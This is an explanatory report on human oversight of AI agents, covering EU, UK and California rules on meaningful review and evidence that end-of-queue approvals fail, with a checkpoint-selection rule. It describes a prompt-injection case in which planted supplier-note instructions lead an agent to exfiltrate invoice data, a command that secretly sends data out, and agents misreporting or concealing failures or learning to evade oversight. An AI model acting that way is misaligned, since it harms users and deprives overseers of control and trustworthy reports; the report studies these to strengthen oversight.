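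- **Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite signs that it is wrong.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 540 tells the officer little without the scale and the main factors behind it.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation.
- **Intervene or stop the system**, with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

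The second item is the weakest because it requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of the bias, which does not ensure that they resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a paper on this clause, argues that the focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and examines how hard the requirement is to enforce. A bank controls working conditions such as the number of applications in a loan officer's queue, but the company that built the agent usually does not.

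Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some law-enforcement and border uses. This is the only rule in the article that plainly requires a checkpoint before action.

The deployer's main oversight duty is in Article 26(2), which the Omnibus left unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists what the people assigned to oversight must have:

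- **Competence.** A loan officer needs to understand lending as well as the software, since otherwise they cannot recognise a bad refusal.
- **Training.** The officer should learn how this particular agent fails.
- **Authority.** The officer's power to override must be real within the bank, as well as available on the screen.
- **Support.** The article does not define this. Enough time and access to the applicant's file seem natural parts of it, but a bank could argue for something narrower, such as a helpdesk.

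Other parts of Article 26 require the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Naming someone to oversee the system will not be enough to show compliance. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that wrongly assume an organisational chart proves human oversight.

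### How the tests differ

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and European guidelines | Power to change the decision | Ability to change it competently | All the relevant data | While the decision is being made; human intervention on request is a separate safeguard |
| UK Article 22A and ICO guidance | Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Competence to alter it | Enough to consider whether the result is appropriate for this person | Before the decision takes effect |
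| California's regulations | Authority to make or change the decision | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | No set moment, but the analysis must be able to change the decision |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26(2) | Power to disregard, override, reverse and stop | Necessary competence and training | The system's abilities and limits, and the means to interpret its output | While the system is in use; no general duty to review each decision |

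The tests agree most on the reviewer's authority, but differ on whether the reviewer has to do anything in a particular case. Under the data-protection laws, the power to override a decision does not by itself count as involvement. The AI Act focuses on whether the system, the training and the organisation make oversight possible, and a bank can arrange all of that without anyone reading a given application.

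### The loan officer who confirms in seconds

Suppose the officer's screen shows the applicant's name, the score and the word "refuse". The officer can open the full file and has authority to approve the loan, but almost never does either. Spending ten seconds on each case, the officer can confirm 360 refusals an hour.

Under the GDPR, a regulator would probably treat these refusals as solely automated because the officer has not considered all the relevant data and the bank has no evidence of a genuine assessment. The bank would then need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. It might argue that it needs automated decisions to enter into loan contracts, but employing an officer to review applications makes that harder to claim. If the score came from an outside agency and the bank drew strongly on it, the agency could also have duties under Article 22.

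In the UK, the refusals would probably count as solely automated too, for the same reason as the manager's red candidates, but that alone would not make them unlawful. The bank could make them without human involvement if it provided the safeguards and used no sensitive data. But it may never have set up the safeguards, because it believes its officer decides every case. Applicants would then have neither a real human decision nor the rights that replace one. The ICO offers employers in this position a choice between meaningful involvement in every decision and automated decisions with the safeguards. Openly automating the refusals might therefore leave applicants better off than keeping the officer's ten-second check.

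The officer would also fail California's definition by not analysing the other relevant information. However, much of a Californian lender's customer data falls outside the state's privacy law because federal financial-privacy law covers it, so the same ten-second review would matter more for an employer rejecting job applicants.

The answer is less certain under the AI Act, once its duties apply. If the agent's provider has built the required controls and the bank has trained the officer and given them real authority, the bank could claim to have met Articles 14 and 26(2). A regulator could reply that an officer handling 360 applications an hour lacks the "necessary support", or that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that rate. Both readings are reasonable, but neither article sets a minimum time or requires the officer to examine every refusal.

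A ten-second review does not automatically fail any of the tests. If the bank lends only to adults and the application shows a verified age of 16, an officer can properly refuse it in ten seconds, because one fact settles the matter. Most refusals depend on income, debts and payment history, which take longer to weigh. The bank would need to show which refusals were simple and what the officer looked at in the others.

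### Whether these duties suit AI agents

Legal scholars disagree about how well the AI Act's oversight duties work for agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse what it does, and that such control is difficult to establish in practice. Agents may act faster than a person can follow, and several may work together. An automatic shutdown requires someone to specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. An agent that has sent money or deleted data may also have no safe state to return to.

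These arguments are strongest against live monitoring. At a checkpoint the agent waits, so its speed matters less and the reviewer can refuse an action before it becomes irreversible. But a checkpoint helps only if the organisation has put it at the right step and the reviewer can see what led up to it, and neither was true of the $480,000 payment.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that, although providers must design or specify oversight measures, the Act does not clearly require deployers to implement them. Article 26 gives some grounds for a stricter reading. It requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and it preserves their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That phrase seems to imply that deployers will implement the measures. A court or regulator may have to settle the point.

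Nannini and colleagues are more confident that the existing law covers agents. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and they argue that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle. They accept that practical guidance is missing. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued none specifically on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft. They also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could lead an agent to evade oversight.

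They argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways that nobody can trace. On this view, the difficulty of overseeing an agent is a reason to redesign it or keep it out of high-risk work, and the law need not accommodate it. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has taken a similar position on data protection. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, quotes one of its directors: "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance." The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026 and has promised dedicated guidance (ICO, 2026).

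Gardhouse and colleagues add that close oversight is costly and may remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Article 14 partly addresses this by tying oversight to risk, so an agent that drafts routine letters for a lender need not have the same controls as one that refuses loans. The cost is harder to avoid for refusals. If the lender saves money only because nobody reads the applications, it has to give up some of that saving before it can claim that a person decided.

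Other critics doubt that individual reviewers are the right safeguard at all. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal by Green to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. The institution would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it before the plan went through democratic review and approval. Institutional oversight could expose a fault that a loan officer seeing one application at a time would miss, such as a model that regularly underestimates self-employed people's income. But it could not correct a particular refusal before the applicant received it, so the two kinds of oversight seem complementary for loans.

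The overseer may also bear liability for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. A bank might give the officer a "stop" button but assign 360 cases an hour with no explanation of the scores, then blame the officer when a refusal proves unlawful. The officer would look responsible because they had the formal power to override, even though the bank's choices had made careful review impossible.

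One reply is that the duties fall on organisations. The provider must make oversight possible, and the deployer must ensure that reviewers have the competence, training, authority and support they need. The Dutch authority fined Uber, and under the GDPR the organisation controlling the data normally answers for an unlawful automated decision. An officer accused of carelessness could also cite Article 26(2) in their defence by showing that the bank never provided the support it owed. But an employer may still discipline the officer, and a professional regulator may investigate them. The ICO's advice that reviewers should not fear a penalty for overriding the system would not help an officer who had agreed with the system.

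## Why an approval at the end of the queue fails

An end-of-queue approval is the easiest checkpoint to add to an existing agent, because the agent's own work does not have to change. An organisation that builds this can truthfully say that a person approved every action. The case against relying on it has five premises:

1. The choice that mattered came earlier in the agent's work.
2. The reviewer sees a conclusion framed by the agent, and approving it is the easiest response.
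3. More items arrive than the reviewers have time to examine.
4. Errors are so rare that approving becomes a habit.
5. The log looks the same whether the reviewer considered the item or merely clicked.

If the premises about timing, framing, volume and habit are true, reviewers will let many bad actions through. If the premise about the log is also true, the organisation cannot show later that any particular approval was a real decision. Every premise has exceptions, so the argument is stronger for some deployments than for others.

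### The choice that mattered came earlier

The reviewer on Wednesday could only decide whether to release the $480,000. The money went to a thief because of a change to the bank details on Monday, which nobody reviewed.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a cumulative authorization failure, in which a step that breaks no rule by itself completes a workflow the user has forbidden. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

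Hossain and colleagues tested how much the history helps by dividing 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
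| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

A reviewer who can see what led up to the last step can still stop the harm there, but even with the best screen in the same table, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Adding the user's instructions and the history to the exact details cut unsafe approvals from 43.3% to 32.5%, or to 24.2% when the relevant steps were linked. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, linking them gave no advantage over the plain log, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either.

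The study was small, and the difference between the linked history and the plain log could be due to chance. The volunteers were also unpaid and saw far more unsafe requests than a real reviewer would, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Reviewers may not read the history even when it is on the screen. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The command they missed most often, "npm run analyze", runs whatever script the project's settings file contains. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside server, yet 64.7% of players approved the command.

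Refusing at the end also leaves the earlier fault in place. If Wednesday's reviewer had refused the payment on a hunch, the company would have kept its $480,000, but the thief's account would still have been in the supplier record when the next invoice arrived.

### The agent frames the conclusion

A reviewer at the end of the queue usually starts from the agent's answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on how this affects people's judgement. Besides automation bias, they describe anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. This trust can be misplaced, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work, including reports that conceal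 failures. They argue for a position and select their evidence accordingly, but the biases they describe were already known from older kinds of automation.

Anthropic faced the same problem when it built an automated replacement for the human approver. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead. The software removes the agent's own explanations from the record before the classifier reads it, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic left in the explanations and the tools' outputs, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. By contrast, a conventional approval screen gives the human reviewer a short description of the action and little else.

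Even with an accurate description of an action, a reviewer may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and counted 31 with uninformative approval prompts, which showed commands but not their effects on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

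Approving is also less work, because a payments reviewer who refuses has to find a reason, explain it and perhaps answer a supplier whose money is late.

People do resist agents, though, so the way an agent presents its work does not determine whether they approve it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action.

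These users had asked for the work themselves and could compare the agent's plan or code with what they wanted. The payments reviewer didn't ask for the payment and has to judge it against a supplier record that the agent can edit, which makes the reviewer much more dependent on what the screen shows. A company can change the screen, so this premise describes a common but avoidable fault in approval queues.

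### More payments arrive than two people can check

The two reviewers have a combined 12 hours a day for 600 payments, or 72 seconds per payment. A careful review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing all 600 carefully would take 120 hours a day and require 20 reviewers instead of two.

Suppose the reviewers do every review properly. They finish 60 payments a day and leave 540, so by Friday evening 2,700 payments are waiting and suppliers are complaining.

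If they instead pick 60 payments at random to review carefully and approve the rest unread, they will come across a wrong payment about once every eight working days, while an average of 1.08 wrong payments a day go out unread.

If reviewers divide their time equally, each payment gets 72 seconds, a tenth of the time a proper review takes. That is enough to compare the payee with the supplier record, but not to also read the change history, find the original contract and call the supplier.

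A sensible reviewer would probably give every payment a quick look and save the 12-minute reviews for those that need them. If 30 seconds is enough for an ordinary payment, 600 quick looks take five hours, which leaves seven hours for 35 careful reviews. This works if the quick look shows which 35 payments need more time, but a quick look at Wednesday's payment would have shown a payee that matched the record, which would not have marked it for careful review.

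Better information helps reviewers make better use of their time. The volunteers who saw the linked history took a median of 33.2 seconds, less than half of the 72 seconds the payments reviewers have. But they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the company shouldn't assume that a better screen would make 72 seconds enough.

Reviewers may also run out of attention before they run out of time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one, but by the three-hundredth routine approval, a tired reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action along with the rest. Security teams face a similar problem with alerts. They received an average of 4,484 a day and ignored 67% of them, according to 2023 figures from the security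 company Vectra cited in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026).

People who can switch off approval requests often do. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy found that full automatic approval becomes more common as users gain experience. Skipping approval can cause harm. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking.

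An employee usually cannot turn off the company's approval queue, but clicking through it faster has much the same effect. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. These are self-reports, and the causation could run either way, since code that is hard to understand is also demanding to monitor.

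### Errors are rare, so approving becomes a habit

When one payment in 500 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 300 a day will see no wrong payments on about 55% of days. Long runs of good items affect how well people search for bad ones, and the best evidence for this comes from visual search experiments.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much more quickly that a picture had no tool when tools were rare.

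The effect occurs among experts in real work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months. Readers missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

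Detection can fall much further for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Wrong payments make up 0.2% of the company's queue, and each kind of error, such as a stolen account or a duplicate invoice, is rarer still.

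Looking for a shape in a picture differs from checking a payment, so these miss rates may not carry over to a finance department. If the reviewers did miss 30% of wrong payments, almost two a week would go out even with no time limit on reviews.

Researchers don't fully agree on why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses came from responding too quickly, and that people often caught the mistake if they could correct their last response. Reviewers can't do this if the queue releases the money as soon as they click.

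The most familiar statistic for AI agents is the approval rate. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped checking, because Anthropic says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and even a perfect payments reviewer would approve 99.8% of the queue.

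A better test is to plant an error and see who notices. Anthropic reports doing this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being studied but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

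Anthropic used these results to justify replacing routine prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Some of the decline over a session may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

Players of the browser game did much better, missing about one threat in three. They knew their job was to catch threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. The gap between the two results fits the research on rare targets, although the people, commands and instructions also differed.

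A habit of approving can build up over months as well as within a session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last tenth of people's reviews.

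Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have written better code, which would justify approving more of it. They consider habit the likelier explanation, partly because the reviewers commented less, but better code would need fewer comments too. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which makes a general slide in standards less likely but does not rule out an improvement in the agents. The study offers only suggestive evidence of habit, while the experiments with planted or rare targets give stronger evidence that people miss things.

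Reviewers who rarely see errors may also lose the skill of recognising them. This change is slower, and a company can detect it only by testing for it.

### The log shows only a click

Imagine that a company processes 3,000 payments in a week and six are bad. A reviewer who checks every payment perfectly approves 2,994, while one who approves everything unread approves all 3,000. For each of the 2,994 good payments, both reviewers leave the same kind of entry: a name, a time and the word "approved".

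Investigators mostly look at bad payments that somebody approved, and the log is no more helpful for those. The entry is the same whether a clever fraud deceived a careful reviewer or the reviewer never looked. The company needs to be able to tell these cases apart because, as the earlier test cases showed, the careful reviewer's decision might withstand scrutiny and the other would not.

Timestamps can show that a review was too short to be careful, as when it lasted half a second, but even ten minutes doesn't establish that the reviewer read carefully. In the data of Yu and colleagues, the median time between the submission of a piece of code and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours while reviewers commented less. Most of that time was probably spent waiting in a queue. Recording how long the reviewer had the item open would be better, though a reviewer can also leave a payment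 open while answering the telephone.

A fair objection is that these are problems with thin logs, not final approvals, because a company can record much more than a click. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that would help show whether human approval is effective, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, what the screen displayed and how well reviewers do on a sample of reviews. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong proposals. Without effective approval, the paper argues, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy describes.

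A company that collected all of this would have good evidence of whether its reviewers are generally careful. But a court or a supplier may ask about a single payment, and general rates don't show how that payment was reviewed. The company would also need evidence tied to the payment itself, such as the documents the reviewer opened and the reason they gave.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

The best-known case of high-speed final approval involved doctors and software simpler than an AI agent. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described it in the ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna did not accept the combination, the system flagged the claim, and a company doctor signed off on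 the denials in batches.

According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50. ProPublica also reported that insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

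At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors about 100 hours. A payments reviewer working at that speed could clear the company's daily queue of 600 in 12 minutes, which is how long one careful review should take.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and that the system let it approve correctly coded claims automatically. It later added that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that doctors could resubmit or appeal claims with the wrong codes.

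Part of this reply is reasonable. If a claim has the wrong code, a doctor may have nothing medical to decide, much as a loan officer can refuse a 16-year-old without studying their income. But some patients have a good medical reason for an unusual test, and only someone who reads the file can find it. A denial after treatment can also leave the patient with the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. One issue was whether Cigna could rely on an algorithm under health plans that promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court ruled on whether the complaint was adequate and did not decide whether the doctors had really reviewed the insurance claims.

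The 1.2 seconds is an average, so it cannot show how long a doctor spent on any one patient's claim, but it makes it very hard to argue that doctors read most of the files. The best evidence that the approvals meant little came from the same records that documented a doctor's approval of each denial.

### When a weak check replaces a better one

A weak check might seem better than none. If the payments reviewers caught 13.6% of wrong payments, the share that Anthropic's testers caught, they would stop about one every six working days. Stopping a single large one could save enough to cover their wages.

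Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that they rely on people to do things that research suggests people cannot reliably do. The promise of oversight then makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person seems to be guarding against its faults. It also lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that person. This is why Green proposed making institutions justify their use of such systems, as discussed earlier.

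The same thing could happen at the payments company. If managers believe reviewers will catch fraud, they may decide not to pay someone to phone suppliers whenever bank details change, although a call to the supplier on Monday would probably have exposed the false account. The company would then rely on a queue that stops one wrong payment every six days and go without a control that might stop more.

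Green wrote about governments' use of algorithms, mainly those that make predictions or recommendations, so his findings do not measure how well people oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite him, argue that the gap is at least as wide for agents. They point out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, a consultant, who compares the phrase "human in the loop" to a request to sign a form that nobody reads.

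### Where final review does catch errors

Banks have long had a second employee approve large payments, and software teams review code before they release it. Both checks come near the end of the work and catch errors. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people asked for changes in 11.2% of their earliest reviews of agents' code, and often left comments without approving anything. Reviewers can therefore make real decisions at the last stage, but the conditions for these reviews are often better than in an agent's approval queue.

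A code reviewer can usually see every line that will change, so the important earlier choices are visible in the review and do not have to be reconstructed from a log. The malicious script in the browser game shows how this can fail, because the command that players approved ran code stored elsewhere. A payment is more like that command than like a typical code change, so a final review would work only if it showed recent changes to the supplier record alongside the amount and the payee.

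The reviewer also needs evidence from a source other than the person or agent who prepared the item. A bank employee who only rereads a colleague's transfer entry may miss an error that looks consistent on the screen, but can catch it by comparing the transfer with the customer's signed instruction or by calling the customer on a number the bank already holds.

Research on visual search gives some reason to doubt that adding a second reviewer is enough by itself. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that having two people search for the same rare targets helped in one study but not in another. Making people wait before they answered did not remove the problem either. The searchers in those experiments looked at the same pictures, so the findings apply less to a second reviewer who has a different source of information.

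The queue must be short enough for reviewers to check every item in the time they have. A bank can require a second approval only for transfers above a certain amount, which keeps thousands of small ones out of the queue. Reviewers also need to encounter faults often enough to keep expecting them. Code reviewers find something to correct fairly often, but each payments reviewer in the invented company encounters only about three wrong payments a week among 1,500 items.

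Refusal also has to be routine. When a code reviewer asks for changes, the author makes them and resubmits the code, and nobody treats this as unusual. But a payments reviewer who delays a supplier's payment may have to justify the delay to a manager. If managers count only late payments, reviewers will learn to avoid causing them.

Code review is rarely the only protection. Automated tests run before the release, and a team can often restore the earlier version, so a fault that a reviewer misses does not necessarily cause lasting harm. Still, review misses some faults. *SWE-chat* found that code written only by agents introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written only by people, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. Users pushed back about equally often regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. The projects may have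 differed in other ways, but frequent objections to an agent's work evidently do not ensure that its faults are found.

Anthropic's advice fits these conditions. Anthropic makes its classifier the default for routine actions but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Such changes are fewer than routine commands, and the reviewer is more likely to understand what is at stake.

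For the payments company, a final review that met the conditions would cover about 60 payments a day, show recent changes to supplier records, and let reviewers call a supplier before releasing the money without being blamed for the delay. A reviewer would have had a fair chance of stopping the $480,000 payment on Wednesday if the company had chosen it as one of the 60, but the false bank details would still have been in the supplier record since Monday.

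## Which actions need a checkpoint, and at what moment

The payments company can review about 60 of its agent's actions a day, so it has to choose which ones to review and when. A review can come no later than the last reversible moment, when a refusal can still prevent the harm or the company can still undo it. For a bank transfer, this is just before the money leaves.

Review must happen by the last reversible moment, but it is often better done earlier. Monday's change of bank details could be reversed until Wednesday, because no money had yet gone to the new account. A reviewer on Monday would have had the email on the screen and two days to telephone the supplier. That call would also have protected every later payment to the supplier.

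Software can sometimes postpone the deadline. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), has a companion report on managing agents. That report describes Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. An undo stack could restore the supplier's old bank details, but it could not recover the $480,000. For payments, the company would gain more from holding each transfer for a few hours before sending it to the bank.

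### Four placements

A company can place a checkpoint when the agent proposes a plan, before it takes a consequential step, whenever it is uncertain, or before the finished result is released.

| Placement | Example in the payments company | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the plan | Before the agent starts a new kind of task | A wrong goal, an unsafe method, access the task doesn't need | Anything that arises later, such as a fraudulent email |
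| Before a consequential step | Before the agent changes bank details or sends a payment | A wrong account, payee or amount | Harm from a step that nobody listed as consequential, or from several steps together |
| When the agent is uncertain | When an invoice could belong to either of two suppliers | Ambiguous instructions, missing or conflicting data | Errors the agent makes confidently |
| Before release of the result | Before the day's batch of payments goes to the bank | Duplicates, odd totals and other faults visible in the finished work | Harm that earlier steps have already done, or false data that makes the result look right |

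Reviewing a plan is efficient because one correction applies to all the work that follows. Someone reading the payment agent's plan could object that it changes bank details based only on an email. People also seem to take plans seriously, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than requests for single actions. But approving a plan achieves little unless the software makes the agent follow it, because an agent that reads a planted instruction halfway through may depart from the plan.

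Putting a checkpoint before each consequential step requires a good list of those steps. The payments company listed payments but left out changes to bank details.

An agent that pauses when it is uncertain can save reviewers a lot of time if it recognises doubtful cases. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that agents check in with people more often as tasks become more complex. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they check in at the right moments. An agent that believes a fraudulent email has no reason to pause. A company can rely less on the agent's judgement by having separate code check for unusual actions, such as a payment three times larger than any earlier one to the same supplier.

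If a review before release is the only checkpoint, it becomes an end-of-queue approval. It is more useful for checking the whole batch, because a reviewer may notice a duplicate invoice only when both payments are on the same screen.

The companion report supports combining these placements. Its principle on human oversight calls for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", which should reflect how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Bengio and colleagues consider it impossible for people to approve every action in a long chain, so the principle also covers live monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. They cite the four triggers in IMDA's framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-set boundaries. The Consensus is not a policy document, and the companion report acknowledges that the evidence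 for its recommended practices varies considerably in maturity.

The principle also allows an organisation to relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but proving this can take a long time. If reviewers checked 1,500 randomly chosen payments and found no errors, having missed none, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 500 was wrong, using the standard approximation of three divided by the number of error-free cases. Showing that fewer than one in 5,000 was wrong would take 15,000 error-free payments, or 250 working days at 60 a day. Even then, the company could not use the sample to estimate the risk from a thief who had not yet tried to steal.

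### A rule for selecting actions

Reviewing an action is worth the cost when **p × L × d > c**, where:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong
- L is the loss that the company could not recover if it were wrong
- d is the chance that a review catches the error
- c is the cost of the review.

Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss from letting the action through unchecked. Multiplying that by d gives the part of the loss that a review would prevent.

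At the payments company, one payment in 500 is wrong, so p is 0.002. Suppose a careful 12-minute review catches 60% of errors and costs $18. A review then pays for itself when L exceeds 18 ÷ (0.002 × 0.6), or $15,000. For Wednesday's payment of $480,000, a review would save $576 on average, 32 times its cost. For a $2,000 payment, it would save $2.40.

Suppose 45 payments a day exceed $15,000, and the company reviews each one. It also reviews every change of bank details when the agent makes it, which adds eight reviews a day. The total of 53 is within the daily capacity of 60.

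Changes to bank details deserve a review whatever the size of the next invoice, because they are more often fraudulent and one false account can receive many payments. If one change in 50 were fraudulent, a review would pay for itself whenever the company might send more than $1,500 to the new account before anyone noticed the fraud.

The other 555 payments go out without human review, and on average 1.1 of them a day will be wrong. If these payments average $2,000, reviewing all of them would cost $9,990 a day and prevent about $1,330 in losses. The company would do better to accept those losses or find a cheaper check.

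The rule doesn't account for how many actions the reviewers can check. If 100 payments a day exceeded $15,000, each review would save more than it cost, so the company would gain by hiring more reviewers. Until it hires them, its two reviewers should check the 60 actions with the largest expected savings. Checking all 100 in the same hours would force them to hurry, which would lower d.

### Where the rule fails

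The rule measures the company's losses in money, so it works badly when an action affects someone's rights. A bank that wrongly refuses a $5,000 loan may lose a few hundred dollars in interest, far too little to justify a review, while the applicant may lose a home or a job. The bank could add the applicant's loss to L, but an unfair refusal is hard to price, and the data-protection laws don't depend on how much the lender could lose. For such decisions, the bank should consider the law and the effect on the applicant before the cost of a review.

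The rule also treats each action separately, although one fault can cause many errors. If the agent misread a currency and overpaid 300 small invoices by $400 each, the company would lose $120,000 without any payment reaching the threshold. One reviewer's mistake can also lead to another's. Two independent reviews that each caught 60% of errors would together miss only 16%. But if Monday's reviewer wrongly accepted the new bank details, Wednesday's reviewer would see a confirmed account, and the second review might add almost nothing.

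The company may not know p, because one in 500 is an average and the true rate could be much higher for new suppliers or after a developer changes the model behind the agent. A tenfold error in p moves the threshold tenfold, to $1,500 if one payment in 50 is wrong or $150,000 if one in 5,000 is. A thief who learns of the $15,000 threshold can also avoid the checkpoint by asking for $14,900.

Reviewers could watch for this by spending their seven spare reviews a day on randomly chosen payments below the threshold. At an error rate of one payment in 500, they would find an error about once every 119 working days, too rarely to measure the rate. If the rate rose to one in 50, they would find an error about every 12 working days. Random reviews are therefore slow to reveal even a large change, but they mean that a thief cannot be sure of avoiding a reviewer.

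### Harmless steps that add up

A thief could also take the $480,000 in 40 payments of $12,000. Each would be below the threshold and might look like an ordinary invoice. This is another form of the cumulative authorization failure that Hossain and colleagues describe.

Checking each step more carefully may not help if every step is acceptable by itself. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, which accompanies a paper on agents in finance, treats the agent's whole sequence of steps as the main concern. Bengio and colleagues cite similar advice from the non-profit Partnership on AI to look for failures before an action, during it and across sequences of actions in which they compound.

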